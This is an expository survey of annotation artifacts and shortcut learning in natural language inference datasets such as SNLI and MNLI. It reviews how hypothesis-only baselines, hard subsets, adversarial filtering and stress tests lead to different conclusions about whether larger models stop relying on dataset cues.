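# Scale and shortcuts in natural language inference: how the choice of test changes the conclusion

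## Natural language inference and the cues in its datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The premise entails the hypothesis if someone who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, and contradicts it if that person would conclude that it is false. Otherwise, the pair is neutral. The labels are based on everyday judgement rather than formal proof. For example, a caption about males playing soccer entails that some men are playing a sport, because readers know that soccer is a sport.

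Researchers adopted the task as a measure of language understanding because it draws on word meaning, negation, quantity, tense and much else, yet the answer is a single label that is easy to score. It still has some use for evaluating large language models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Inference* that NLI benchmarks separate models at different stages of training and that not all of the benchmarks are saturated. But a model can also get labels right by learning the writing habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Researchers disagree about whether larger models stop doing this, and a good part of the disagreement comes from how they test it.

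### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, by showing crowd workers the caption of a photo without the photo. Each worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses, so the labels were balanced by design. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. Using photo captions meant that both sentences in a pair could be read as describing the same scene. This matters because "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat.

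Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe MultiNLI (MNLI), a corpus of 433,000 pairs, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They kept the rule of one hypothesis per label but took the premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training data. Test items from those five form the "matched" set, and items from the other five form the "mismatched" set. In-domain accuracy for MNLI means accuracy on the matched set.

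Both teams had four more people label each development and test pair, and kept a label if at least three of the five agreed. This check can catch a wrong label but not a writing habit repeated across thousands of correctly labelled pairs.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates three such habits with one SNLI premise: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

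| Label | Hypothesis | What the worker did |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Removed detail: the sexes, the sticks and the selling are gone |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Added a purpose that the premise does not mention |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Added a negation |

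All three labels are correct, but a reader who had seen a few hundred SNLI items could make a decent guess at each without seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues call a pattern in a dataset an annotation artifact if it predicts the label because of how annotators wrote the items. A shortcut is a model's use of such a pattern instead of the relation between premise and hypothesis. Much of the argument about scale depends on distinguishing the artifact in the data from the model's use of it.

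### Which words give the label away

To find the telling words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training hypotheses:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when the word and the label are independent, and positive when the word occurs under that label more often than expected by chance. With three equally common labels, its maximum is log 3, reached when a word occurs under only one label. Before computing it, they added 100 to every count, which pulls the values for rare words toward zero. A word seen ten times, always in contradictions, gets counts of 110, 100 and 100 and a value near zero, while a word seen ten thousand times, always in contradictions, keeps nearly its full value.

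The words most strongly associated with entailment are generic. "Animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" replace specific words like "dog", "guitar" and "beach", and "some" or "at least" replaces an exact number. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain modifiers and superlatives ("tall", "sad", "favorite"), "because", and clauses of purpose, which add plausible details that the premise does not settle. The words most strongly associated with contradiction are negations ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing"), along with "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

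Length also carries information. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the label's base rate, so the two measures agree apart from the smoothing. In SNLI, they counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody", all in contradictions, 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions, and 44 of "tall", 93% of them in neutral hypotheses.

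Negation is far more common in MNLI than in SNLI, but it is a weaker cue to the label. Williams and colleagues found it in 31% of MNLI development pairs, against 5% in SNLI. Of the MNLI pairs with negation, 48% are contradictions, compared with the third or so expected if negation were unrelated to the label.

The instructions may partly explain these habits. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", SNLI's workers saw an example of an entailment ("There are animals outdoors"), a neutral sentence ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick") and a contradiction ("The pets are sitting on a couch"). Gururangan and colleagues suspect that these examples primed workers to generalise and to add purposes. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the negations, since the sample contradiction has none. Poliak and colleagues give what seems a better explanation for those, which is that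 workers could write a negation quickly and had no incentive to write a subtler contradiction.

Negation is an awkward case for the word "artifact", because denying a claim is the natural way to contradict it. In the lecture slides *Natural Language Inference*, Potts still counts it as an artifact, arguing that one could build a dataset in which negation went with the other labels without confusing human readers. In the running example, if the premise said that the woman is giving her bamboo sticks away, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" would become an entailment.

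### What hypothesis-only scores prove

A hypothesis-only classifier is given the hypothesis without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained one with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. The classifier correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set, 53.9% of matched MNLI and 52.3% of mismatched MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would be correct about 35% of the time.

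Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose the classifier can identify the label from the cues for some items and picks at random among the three labels for the rest. Then an accuracy of 67.0% means that it can identify the label for about half of SNLI, and 53.9% means that it can do so for about 31% of MNLI. This model is crude, but it is a better guide than the raw scores to how much the cues reveal.

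The fastText figure is a lower bound on the accuracy possible from the hypothesis alone, because stronger classifiers score higher. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural hypothesis-only model that reached 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on the matched MNLI development set. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports 61.66% on MNLI for T5-1.1-large, a pretrained language model.

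None of these scores can show that a model trained on whole pairs uses the cues. The hypothesis-only classifier is a different model, and it had only the cues to use. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare it to a person who learns a task from examples with the relevant context removed. That person has to rely on giveaways, but might have learned the task properly from the full examples.

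They then tested the point on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, after training it on full SNLI pairs. They picked 300 test items that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. A model that read only the hypothesis would have kept its old answer and failed. The full-input RoBERTa mostly followed the premise. It gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment.

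Elazar and colleagues automated the idea. They replace the premise with one drawn at random from another item, which nearly always makes the pair neutral, and measure how often a model drops its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. They call this share attentiveness. Models fine-tuned on MNLI changed their answer between 46.9% and 81.8% of the time, so they often kept an answer even when the new premise was unrelated. On reading-comprehension datasets, models that saw only part of the input beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, which shows that cues were available. But models trained on the full input were more than 95% attentive, so they hardly relied on those cues.

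A dataset with a low hypothesis-only score can still contain shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) planted one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the two together revealed the label. When the items consist of nothing but the code words, a hypothesis-only classifier stays at chance, while a full-input model can score perfectly without any inference. A similar shortcut occurs naturally in SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist wholly of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this overlap.

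### What "scale removes shortcuts" can mean

The claim has at least three readings:

- Larger models score higher on items where the cues do not help.
- Larger models lose less on those items relative to ordinary ones, so that the gap between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the diagnostic items shrinks.
- Larger models' answers no longer change when only the cue changes.

A larger model can be more accurate than a smaller one on items where cues do not help, yet have a wider gap between its accuracy on those items and on ordinary ones. For example, a hypothetical small model might score 80% on ordinary items and 60% on items where cues do not help, while a larger one scores 90% and 68%. The larger model is 8 points better without the cues, but its gap is 22 points instead of 20.

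Neither figure settles whether the answers depend on the cue, because a model that can work from the premise may still rely on "not" when it sees one. One way to test this would be to reword the bamboo-stick contradiction without "not", as "A woman is giving all her sticks away for free", and check whether the answer stays the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which concerns models that judge where another system went wrong, uses this design. It moves a cue and leaves the error in place, so any change in the answer comes from the cue. Strictly speaking, only this kind of stability would show that a shortcut has gone, because a model can become more accurate and still use the shortcut whenever the cue appears.

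"Scale" here means the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) within one model family. Many comparisons also change the pretraining data, the architecture, or whether the model is fine-tuned (trained further on labelled NLI pairs) or prompted (given the question in words). The attentiveness scores that Elazar and colleagues report for MNLI show how much these differences matter. The prompted models in this table saw no worked examples.

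| Model family | Use | Base | Large | 3B or XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 74.6% | 64.3% | – |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 73.4% | 69.8% | – |
| DeBERTa | Fine-tuned | 78.8% | 68.6% | – |
| T5 | Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 71.5% | – |
| T5-1.1 | Fine-tuned | 46.9% | 79.4% | – |
| Flan-T5 | Fine-tuned | 81.8% | 77.1% | – |
| T5 | Prompted | 76.6% | 72.9% | 70.5% |
| Flan-T5 | Prompted | 66.5% | 94.8% | 98.9% |

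In five of the six fine-tuned families, the larger model is less attentive to the premise. When Flan-T5 is prompted instead of fine-tuned, the effect of size reverses. Flan-T5 is T5 with extra training on 1,836 tasks phrased as instructions, and prompted models without that training get worse with size. The original T5 and T5-1.1 differ by 34 points at base size, and one difference between them is that the original's pretraining included labelled examples from standard language tasks. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered GPT-3's attentiveness from 92.9% with none to 62.0% with three per label, while its accuracy rose.

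I would not draw strong conclusions from any single row, because each model is scored on a slightly different set of items and a model that only checks for shared words would look attentive. But someone who compared only two of these models could reach either conclusion about size, depending on the pair. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) includes a cleaner pair, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the language model OLMo 3, which were trained on the same data.

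Researchers have used four kinds of test to check the claim about scale. A hard subset keeps only the test items that a given hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. A stress test alters items by rule to target one known weakness, for example by appending a phrase that contains a negation word. For a counterfactually revised example, a person minimally edits an item's premise or hypothesis so that a different label becomes correct. A contrast set groups a test item with close variants that usually have different labels, and the model is scored on the group as a whole.

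## Hard subsets: test items a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong

The same classifier that exposes the cues in SNLI and MNLI can also sort their test items. Gururangan and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Train a hypothesis-only classifier on the training set.
2. Run it on the test hypotheses.
3. Put the items it labels correctly into an easy subset and the rest into a hard subset.
4. Train an ordinary NLI model on complete training pairs, then score it on each subset.

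The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" would probably be in the easy subset, because the word "not" leads the classifier to guess contradiction, which is the correct label. If the premise were changed so that she gives the sticks away, the same guess would be wrong and the item would be hard.

*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) reports 3,261 hard and 6,563 easy items in SNLI's test set. Its own fastText split of MNLI's matched development set has 4,583 hard and 5,232 easy items.

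Gururangan and colleagues evaluated three neural models: the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN). None of them is a pretrained language model.

| Model | SNLI full | SNLI hard | SNLI easy | MNLI matched full | MNLI hard | MNLI easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 85.3% |
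| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% | 92.6% | 74.1% | 59.3% | 86.2% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% | 77.0% | 64.1% | 87.6% |

They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts, partly because most of the correct answers fall on easy items. This is weak evidence on SNLI, where two thirds of the items are easy. About 72% of DIIN's correct answers are on easy items, but a model that was equally accurate on both subsets would still have 67% of its correct answers there. A correct answer on an easy item also doesn't show that the model used the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger drew their 300 items from what is effectively an easy subset, and RoBERTa still followed most of the rewritten premises.

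The gap between easy and hard accuracy, about 21 points for DIIN on SNLI, is better evidence of reliance on cues. But it doesn't measure that reliance alone, because the hard items still contain cues and are more difficult than the easy ones in other ways.

### What filtering leaves behind

Results in *Grounded Textual Entailment* (Vu, Greco and colleagues, 2018) suggest that SNLI's hard subset is biased, although the paper calls it "unbiased". The paper's hypothesis-only LSTM, an older type of neural network, scored 68.5% on the whole test set and 25.6% on the hard subset. If the hard hypotheses contained no cues, it should have scored about 33% on them. It scored lower because many of them contain cues that point to the wrong label.

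Gururangan and colleagues had warned of this, using the word "no" as their example. About 83% of the SNLI training hypotheses that contain "no" are contradictions. If the classifier answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears, then out of 100 such test items, the 83 contradictions go to the easy subset and the other 17 go to the hard one. In the hard subset, "no" then perfectly predicts that the label is *not* contradiction.

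Because of this reversal, a model trained on the original data gets all 17 items wrong if it relies on "no". A model trained only on hard items could use the reversed cue as a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggested balancing cues across labels instead of deleting the items that contain them. They also pointed out that easy items teach real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

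Vu and colleagues' results for BiMPM, another model without language-model pretraining, may reflect the penalty. BiMPM scored 72.6% on the whole hard subset but 51% on the hard items that contain a negation. However, there are only 55 such items, and negated sentences may be more difficult anyway.

Hard items can also contain cues that point the right way but involve the premise. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* demonstrates this with BERT, a pretrained language model. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI. When the researchers gave it one more word, the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points is 15% of the 29.9 points that the hypothesis-only version had missed, so one added noun was enough to solve 15% of the "hard" items. (The researchers used their own BERT for the split, not the 2018 fastText classifier.)

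One of the newly solved items has the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." From the hypothesis alone, BERT predicted entailment. The most similar training hypotheses described crying boys, and so did their premises. When it was also given the word "camera" from the premise, BERT correctly predicted contradiction, and the most similar training items had premises about children smiling at cameras. Premises that mention a camera tend to describe people smiling, so "camera" with "crying" suggests a contradiction, even though the word "camera" does not tell a reader whether this boy is crying.

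The 15% probably overstates how much of the hard subset such tricks can solve, because a single noun can also be legitimate evidence. In another solved item, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys." Knowing that the premise ended in "train" would give a reader some reason to think of a toy train. Still, the camera example shows that a model can get a hard item right without reading what the premise says about the boy.

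### A different classifier gives a different subset

A hard subset's share of the test set is the error rate of the classifier used to select it. On SNLI, that share is 33% for the 2018 fastText classifier and 30% for the hypothesis-only BERT. In *PECO*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a hypothesis-only RoBERTa-large that reached 71.6% accuracy on SNLI and about 60% on MNLI, which would leave hard subsets of about 28% and 40%. The fastText hard subset is 46% of MNLI.

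Which items count as hard also depends on the classifier, even when two classifiers have similar accuracy. The LSTM of Vu and colleagues was only 1.5 points more accurate than fastText on SNLI, but about 670 of its roughly 3,100 errors, more than a fifth, were on items in fastText's easy subset (both counts are calculated from the LSTM's scores).

*HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) splits the test sets by explicit patterns instead of a classifier's errors. A pattern is a sequence of up to three words from the hypothesis, possibly with other words in between. It counts if it occurs in at least 50 training hypotheses and more than 80% of those hypotheses have the same label (70% for MNLI). An item is easy if all its patterns point to the correct label, and hard if all of them point to other labels. Items with no patterns, or with conflicting ones, go into neither subset.

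One hard item pairs a premise about a bare-chested man squeezing into a toilet seat with the hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The label is entailment, but "no" points to contradiction and "his way" to neutral.

The two subsets contain 327 and 1,760 SNLI test items. Liu and colleagues list the smaller number as the easy subset, but the order is almost certainly reversed, since patterns that are right more than 80% of the time should produce far more easy items than hard ones. They scored six models on their own subsets and on the 2018 hard subset:

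| Model | SNLI full | 2018 hard | Pattern-based hard | Pattern-based easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| DAM | 85.8% | 72.0% | 62.1% | 97.8% |
| ESIM | 87.6% | 75.2% | 68.2% | 97.7% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 80.3% | 71.2% | 98.2% |
| XLNet | 90.9% | 80.7% | 73.6% | 98.0% |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | 82.7% | 75.8% | 98.9% |

Every model scores 7 to 10 points lower on the pattern-based hard subset than on the 2018 subset. This is expected because every item in the pattern-based subset has a strong cue to a wrong label, while the 2018 subset also includes items with only weak cues, where the classifier guessed wrong. The models rank in the same order on both subsets.

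The last three models are pretrained and do better than the others, but all three are base-sized, so the table is evidence about pretraining and architecture rather than scale. Small differences in score mean little here, since two points on 327 items is about seven answers. Scores also vary between runs. Liu and colleagues got 75.2% for ESIM on the 2018 subset, where Gururangan and colleagues had got 71.3%. That 3.9-point difference, for the same architecture on the same items, is almost as large as the difference between ESIM and BERT.

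### Filtering with a strong model that sees both sentences

A hypothesis-only filter cannot remove cues like "camera" with "crying". AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is an attempt to remove cues of any kind, including ones nobody has thought of. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Fine-tune a strong model, such as RoBERTa-large, on 10% of the training pairs, and set those pairs aside.
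2. Use the model to turn each remaining pair, premise and hypothesis together, into a list of numbers (its features).
3. Split the pairs at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other part.
4. Compute each pair's predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the pairs with the highest scores, and repeat from step 3 until too few pairs score above a set threshold.

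Filtering cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. Le Bras and colleagues trained models on the filtered data and tested them on filtered development items. They repeated the procedure with features from BERT and from ESIM. The human figures come from the five labels that SNLI's annotators gave each item.

| | Full SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
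|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Humans | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 pairs chosen at random. On MNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from about 90% to 66.2%.

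Some evidence suggests that AFLite removes real shortcuts. On HANS, a test set aimed at models that rely on words shared between premise and hypothesis, RoBERTa-large did better when trained on the 182,000 pairs kept by a milder version of the filter than when trained on all 550,000. On one type of HANS item, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. But the filtered data still contain cues, since a hypothesis-only RoBERTa gets 48.5%, where guessing among three equally common labels would give 33%. The filter also removes easy inferences, because it removes whatever is predictable from the full pair. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge this, and the 10-point fall in human accuracy is consistent with it.

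The choice of filter also changes the gap between the models. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on the full data, by 9.6 points when BERT is the filter, and by 5.6 points when RoBERTa is the filter.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this effect with 18 pretrained models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered the evaluation items but not the training data, using each model in turn as the filter. Stronger filters generally produced lower scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest filter, a large version of DeBERTa.

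The ranking of the models changed from filter to filter. Strong filters distorted it badly on SNLI and MNLI, partly because scores bunched between 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places. Nearly every model also fell several places when the items had been filtered with a separately fine-tuned copy of the same pretrained model, and none rose. The errors the two copies share must therefore come largely from their shared pretraining.

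Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose items people wrote to fool a given model. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance in the two rounds aimed at it, while the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance.

A test tends to understate the largest model's advantage over smaller ones in its family if that model selected the items, and to overstate it if a small model did. The 2018 hard subset is fairer in this respect because fastText, which selected its items, shares no pretraining with the models people now test.

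### Harder, ambiguous or mislabelled items

Mislabeled items are also likely to end up in hard subsets. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) lists the ten SNLI test items whose given labels are least predictable for BERT-base. One pairs a premise about a laughing woman with the hypothesis "The women is not laughing" and is labeled entailment, when the correct label is plainly contradiction. A hypothesis-only classifier that associates "not" with contradiction would answer correctly but be marked wrong, so the item would go into the hard subset. A model that understood both sentences perfectly would also be marked wrong on it.

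To estimate roughly how strong the effect could be, suppose that 2% of all labels are wrong, and that the classifier gives the true label 67% of the time and each of the other two labels equally often. It then matches a wrong label about one time in six, so about five sixths of the mislabelled items go into the hard subset, compared with about one third of the correctly labelled items. About 5% of the labels in the hard subset are then wrong, compared with about 0.5% in the easy subset.

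Vu and colleagues checked labels by hand in a random sample of 527 SNLI test pairs, 176 of them from the hard subset. Their table gives these shares of wrong labels:

| | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 7% | 16% | 2% |
| Hard items | 6% | 10% | 1% |

On these figures, hard items have slightly fewer wrong labels. I would not rely on that, because the text contradicts the numbers for a related measure in the same table, so the rows may have been swapped. The denominator of the percentages is also unclear. If they are shares of the items with each label, then 6% to 8% of hard items have a wrong label, whichever row is theirs. That could account for at most about 8 points of DIIN's 21-point gap.

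Ambiguity is harder to measure and may matter more. Exactly three of the five annotators agreed on the label for 1,599 items, about 16% of MNLI's matched development set (*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, 2022). In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items. Models were almost always right on items where people agreed strongly, and barely better than chance where agreement was low. Phang and colleagues found that when AFLite used a stronger model as its filter, annotators agreed less on the items that remained. Agreement was high on the items removed in the first round, whichever model was the filter.

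*MERGE* (2025) found the same pattern. Of the 30 SNLI and MNLI items that every model in its comparison got wrong, 66% had high label variation. In one, the premise says that a man and a woman are signing copies of books, and the hypothesis is "Two people sign copies of their latest novel." Three of five annotators chose entailment, since people mostly sign books they wrote. But the premise doesn't say that the book is their latest, or even a novel, so "neutral" seems at least as good an answer.

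None of these studies measures agreement on the 2018 hard subset itself, so the share of its gap that comes from ambiguity is unknown. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write explanations for an item's possible labels and then judge whether each explanation is valid, which helps separate annotation errors from reasonable disagreement. Removing the errors found this way from training data improved fine-tuned models more than removing the errors human annotators found. Applying this method to a hard subset could show how much of the gap remains on clear, correctly labelled items.

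### What a higher score establishes

A model cannot get hard items right by copying the classifier that selected them, because that classifier gets all of them wrong. A rise in the hard-subset score therefore shows that the model has improved in some other way. Often it will be making better use of the premise, but it may be using another cue, such as "camera" appearing with "crying".

A higher score on the hard subset doesn't show that the model has stopped using the original cues. A model might work out the label from both sentences for 70% of the items in each subset and follow the classifier's cue for the rest. It would score 70% on the hard subset and 100% on the easy one. A larger model that can work out 80% would score 80% and 100%, yet still follow the cue whenever it couldn't work out the label. A model that ignores cues but finds the hard items more difficult for other reasons might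 score 70% and 95%. The two subset scores aren't enough to distinguish these models, and the same is true of the hard-subset scores that researchers have reported for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave each training pair a weight that was larger the less predictable its label was from the hypothesis. With suitable weights, the hypothesis alone says almost nothing about the label, and a hypothesis-only model falls to roughly chance level. They then trained DIIN on the weighted data:

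| Training data | SNLI full | SNLI hard | SNLI easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.0% | 73.8% | 93.5% |
| Weighted | 78.9% | 75.4% | 80.7% |

Accuracy on easy items fell by 13 points, which suggests that cues had helped the original model get many of them right. But accuracy on hard items rose by less than 2 points. If the weighting worked as intended, most of DIIN's errors on hard items had causes other than misleading cues, and the hard-subset score is a poor measure of how much a model uses cues. The weighting may also have made training less effective in general. On MNLI, a similar setting lowered accuracy on hard items by 4 points.

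The gap between easy and hard accuracy responds much more to such changes, but it can shrink even when the model does not improve. Liu and colleagues removed every SNLI training pair that contained a pattern pointing to one label more than half the time. After they balanced the labels, 4% of the data remained. InferSent's gap on their pattern-based subsets fell from 38.3 points to 8.6, but only because its accuracy on the easy items dropped from 97.2% to 64.6%. Its accuracy on the hard items also fell, from 58.9% to 56.0%.

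## Stress tests: distracting phrases, altered words and templates

Stress tests let researchers choose which weakness each item targets, which they can't do with a hard subset because it keeps test items as annotators wrote them. But the altered or computer-generated text in a stress test can be strange, and a model may fail because of that rather than the weakness being tested.

### Six tests built from 100 errors

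Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from the mistakes of the best sentence-encoding model for MNLI at the time, a stacked BiLSTM (several layers of a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions). They sorted a sample of 100 errors by likely cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29%, negation for 13%, missing world knowledge for 12%, antonyms for 5%, numbers for 4%, and long premises and faulty grammar for 3% each. Another 6% were ambiguous even to people, and 26% had no visible cause.

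Six of these causes, covering 57% of the errors, seemed simple enough for a program to reproduce (for grammar, only spelling mistakes). The resulting tests fall into three classes. Competence tests require a particular kind of reasoning, distraction tests add irrelevant material, and the noise test adds typing errors.

| Class | Test | How the program makes an item |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Antonyms | Takes a sentence as the premise and swaps a noun or adjective for its antonym to get the hypothesis ("I love the Cinderella story", "I hate the Cinderella story") |
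| Competence | Numbers | Changes or qualifies a number from an algebra problem ("350 pounds of cement", "less than 750 pounds of cement") |
| Distraction | Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis |
| Distraction | Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Distraction | Length | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise |
| Noise | Spelling | Swaps two neighbouring letters in one word of the hypothesis, or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard |

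Because a program also assigns the labels, Naik and colleagues had three people check samples. At least two of the three agreed with the label on 86% of antonym items and 91% of number items. Agreement was 91% on the word-overlap test and 85% on the length test. They report no figure for the negation test, which is unfortunate because it has the oddest added phrase and produced some of the largest drops.

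### Why an added tautology keeps the label

The distraction tests rely on a small piece of logic. Let p be the premise, h the hypothesis and T a tautology, a statement that is true in every possible situation. Then "h and T" is true in exactly the situations where h is true:

h ∧ T ≡ h

Adding a tautology T to a hypothesis h doesn't change the correct label, because "h and T" is true in exactly the same situations as h. So if a premise p entails h, contradicts it or is neutral toward it, p has the same relation to "h and T". Adding T to the premise doesn't change the label either, because "p and T" is equivalent to p.

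In the running example, the premise about the woman selling bamboo sticks entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock." Adding the negation phrase changes the hypothesis to "There are at least three people on a loading dock and false is not true." The premise still entails it, but a model that associates "not" with contradiction may now answer "contradiction". On items that were already contradictions, this association favors the correct label, so it can cause errors only on the entailed and neutral items.

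The proof guarantees the label under formal logic, but NLI labels are based on everyday judgement. A reader could reasonably decide that a photo caption does not support a remark about truth and falsehood. The 91% agreement on "and true is true" suggests that most people ignore the remark.

### Scores in 2018 and 2020

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, later ran the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the same tests. The table combines these models' scores with those of four of the six models from 2018. Where a test has two versions, the scores are for the matched one.

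| Model | Development set | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 15.1% | 21.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| BiLSTM ensemble with gated attention | 73.7% | 11.6% | 30.3% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Simple BiLSTM | 70.2% | 13.2% | 31.3% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
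| BERT-large | 86.0% | 64.6% | 56.8% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| XLNet-large | 89.2% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 85.3% |

The tests attracted attention because of how poorly models scored on them in 2018. The model that did best on the development set scored 74.2% there, but 39.5% on the negation test and 15.1% on the antonym test, where random guessing would get 33%. Every antonym item is a contradiction, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would get them all right. The 2018 models mostly answered "entailment" instead, because the two sentences in each item share all but one word.

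Pretrained models did far better on antonyms, length and spelling. But RoBERTa-large still scored 31 points lower on negation than on the development set, almost as large a drop as the stacked BiLSTM's 35.

### The word "not", or the odd phrase around it

A drop in accuracy on the negation test may come from models treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, and also from the added phrase making the hypothesis longer, stranger and less similar to the premise. The word-overlap test changes the hypothesis in nearly the same ways without adding "not", so comparing the drops on the two tests gives a rough estimate of how much that word matters.

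The six models of 2018 lost an average of 23 points on the negation test and 17 on the word-overlap test. The three pretrained models lost an average of 30 and 23. In both groups, the word-overlap test's phrase, "and true is true", caused a drop about three quarters as large as the drop on the negation test. If the effects simply add up, "not" accounts for at most the remaining quarter, since "false" and the one extra word may also contribute to it.

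The types of error also suggest that "not" isn't misleading the models. If it were, they should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often. Naik and colleagues found no increase in that error on the negation test, but wrong answers of "neutral" did increase. Aspillaga and colleagues found that BERT labelled 93% of entailed items neutral on this test, and XLNet 91%. They don't say what these are percentages of, but they cannot be shares of all errors, because 93% of BERT's errors would be about 40% of the test, and no label covers more than 35.4% of it. RoBERTa instead labelled 85% of neutral items as entailments.

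BERT and XLNet may still be using a shortcut, though a different one from the shortcut the test targets. Neutral hypotheses in the training data often add details that the premise does not mention, and an added tautology resembles such a detail. Length alone is a poor explanation, because XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points when Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis once, but recovered almost completely as they repeated the phrase up to five times. Adding the phrase to the premise had little effect. Repeating the phrase may make it easier to recognise as padding rather than part of the claim.

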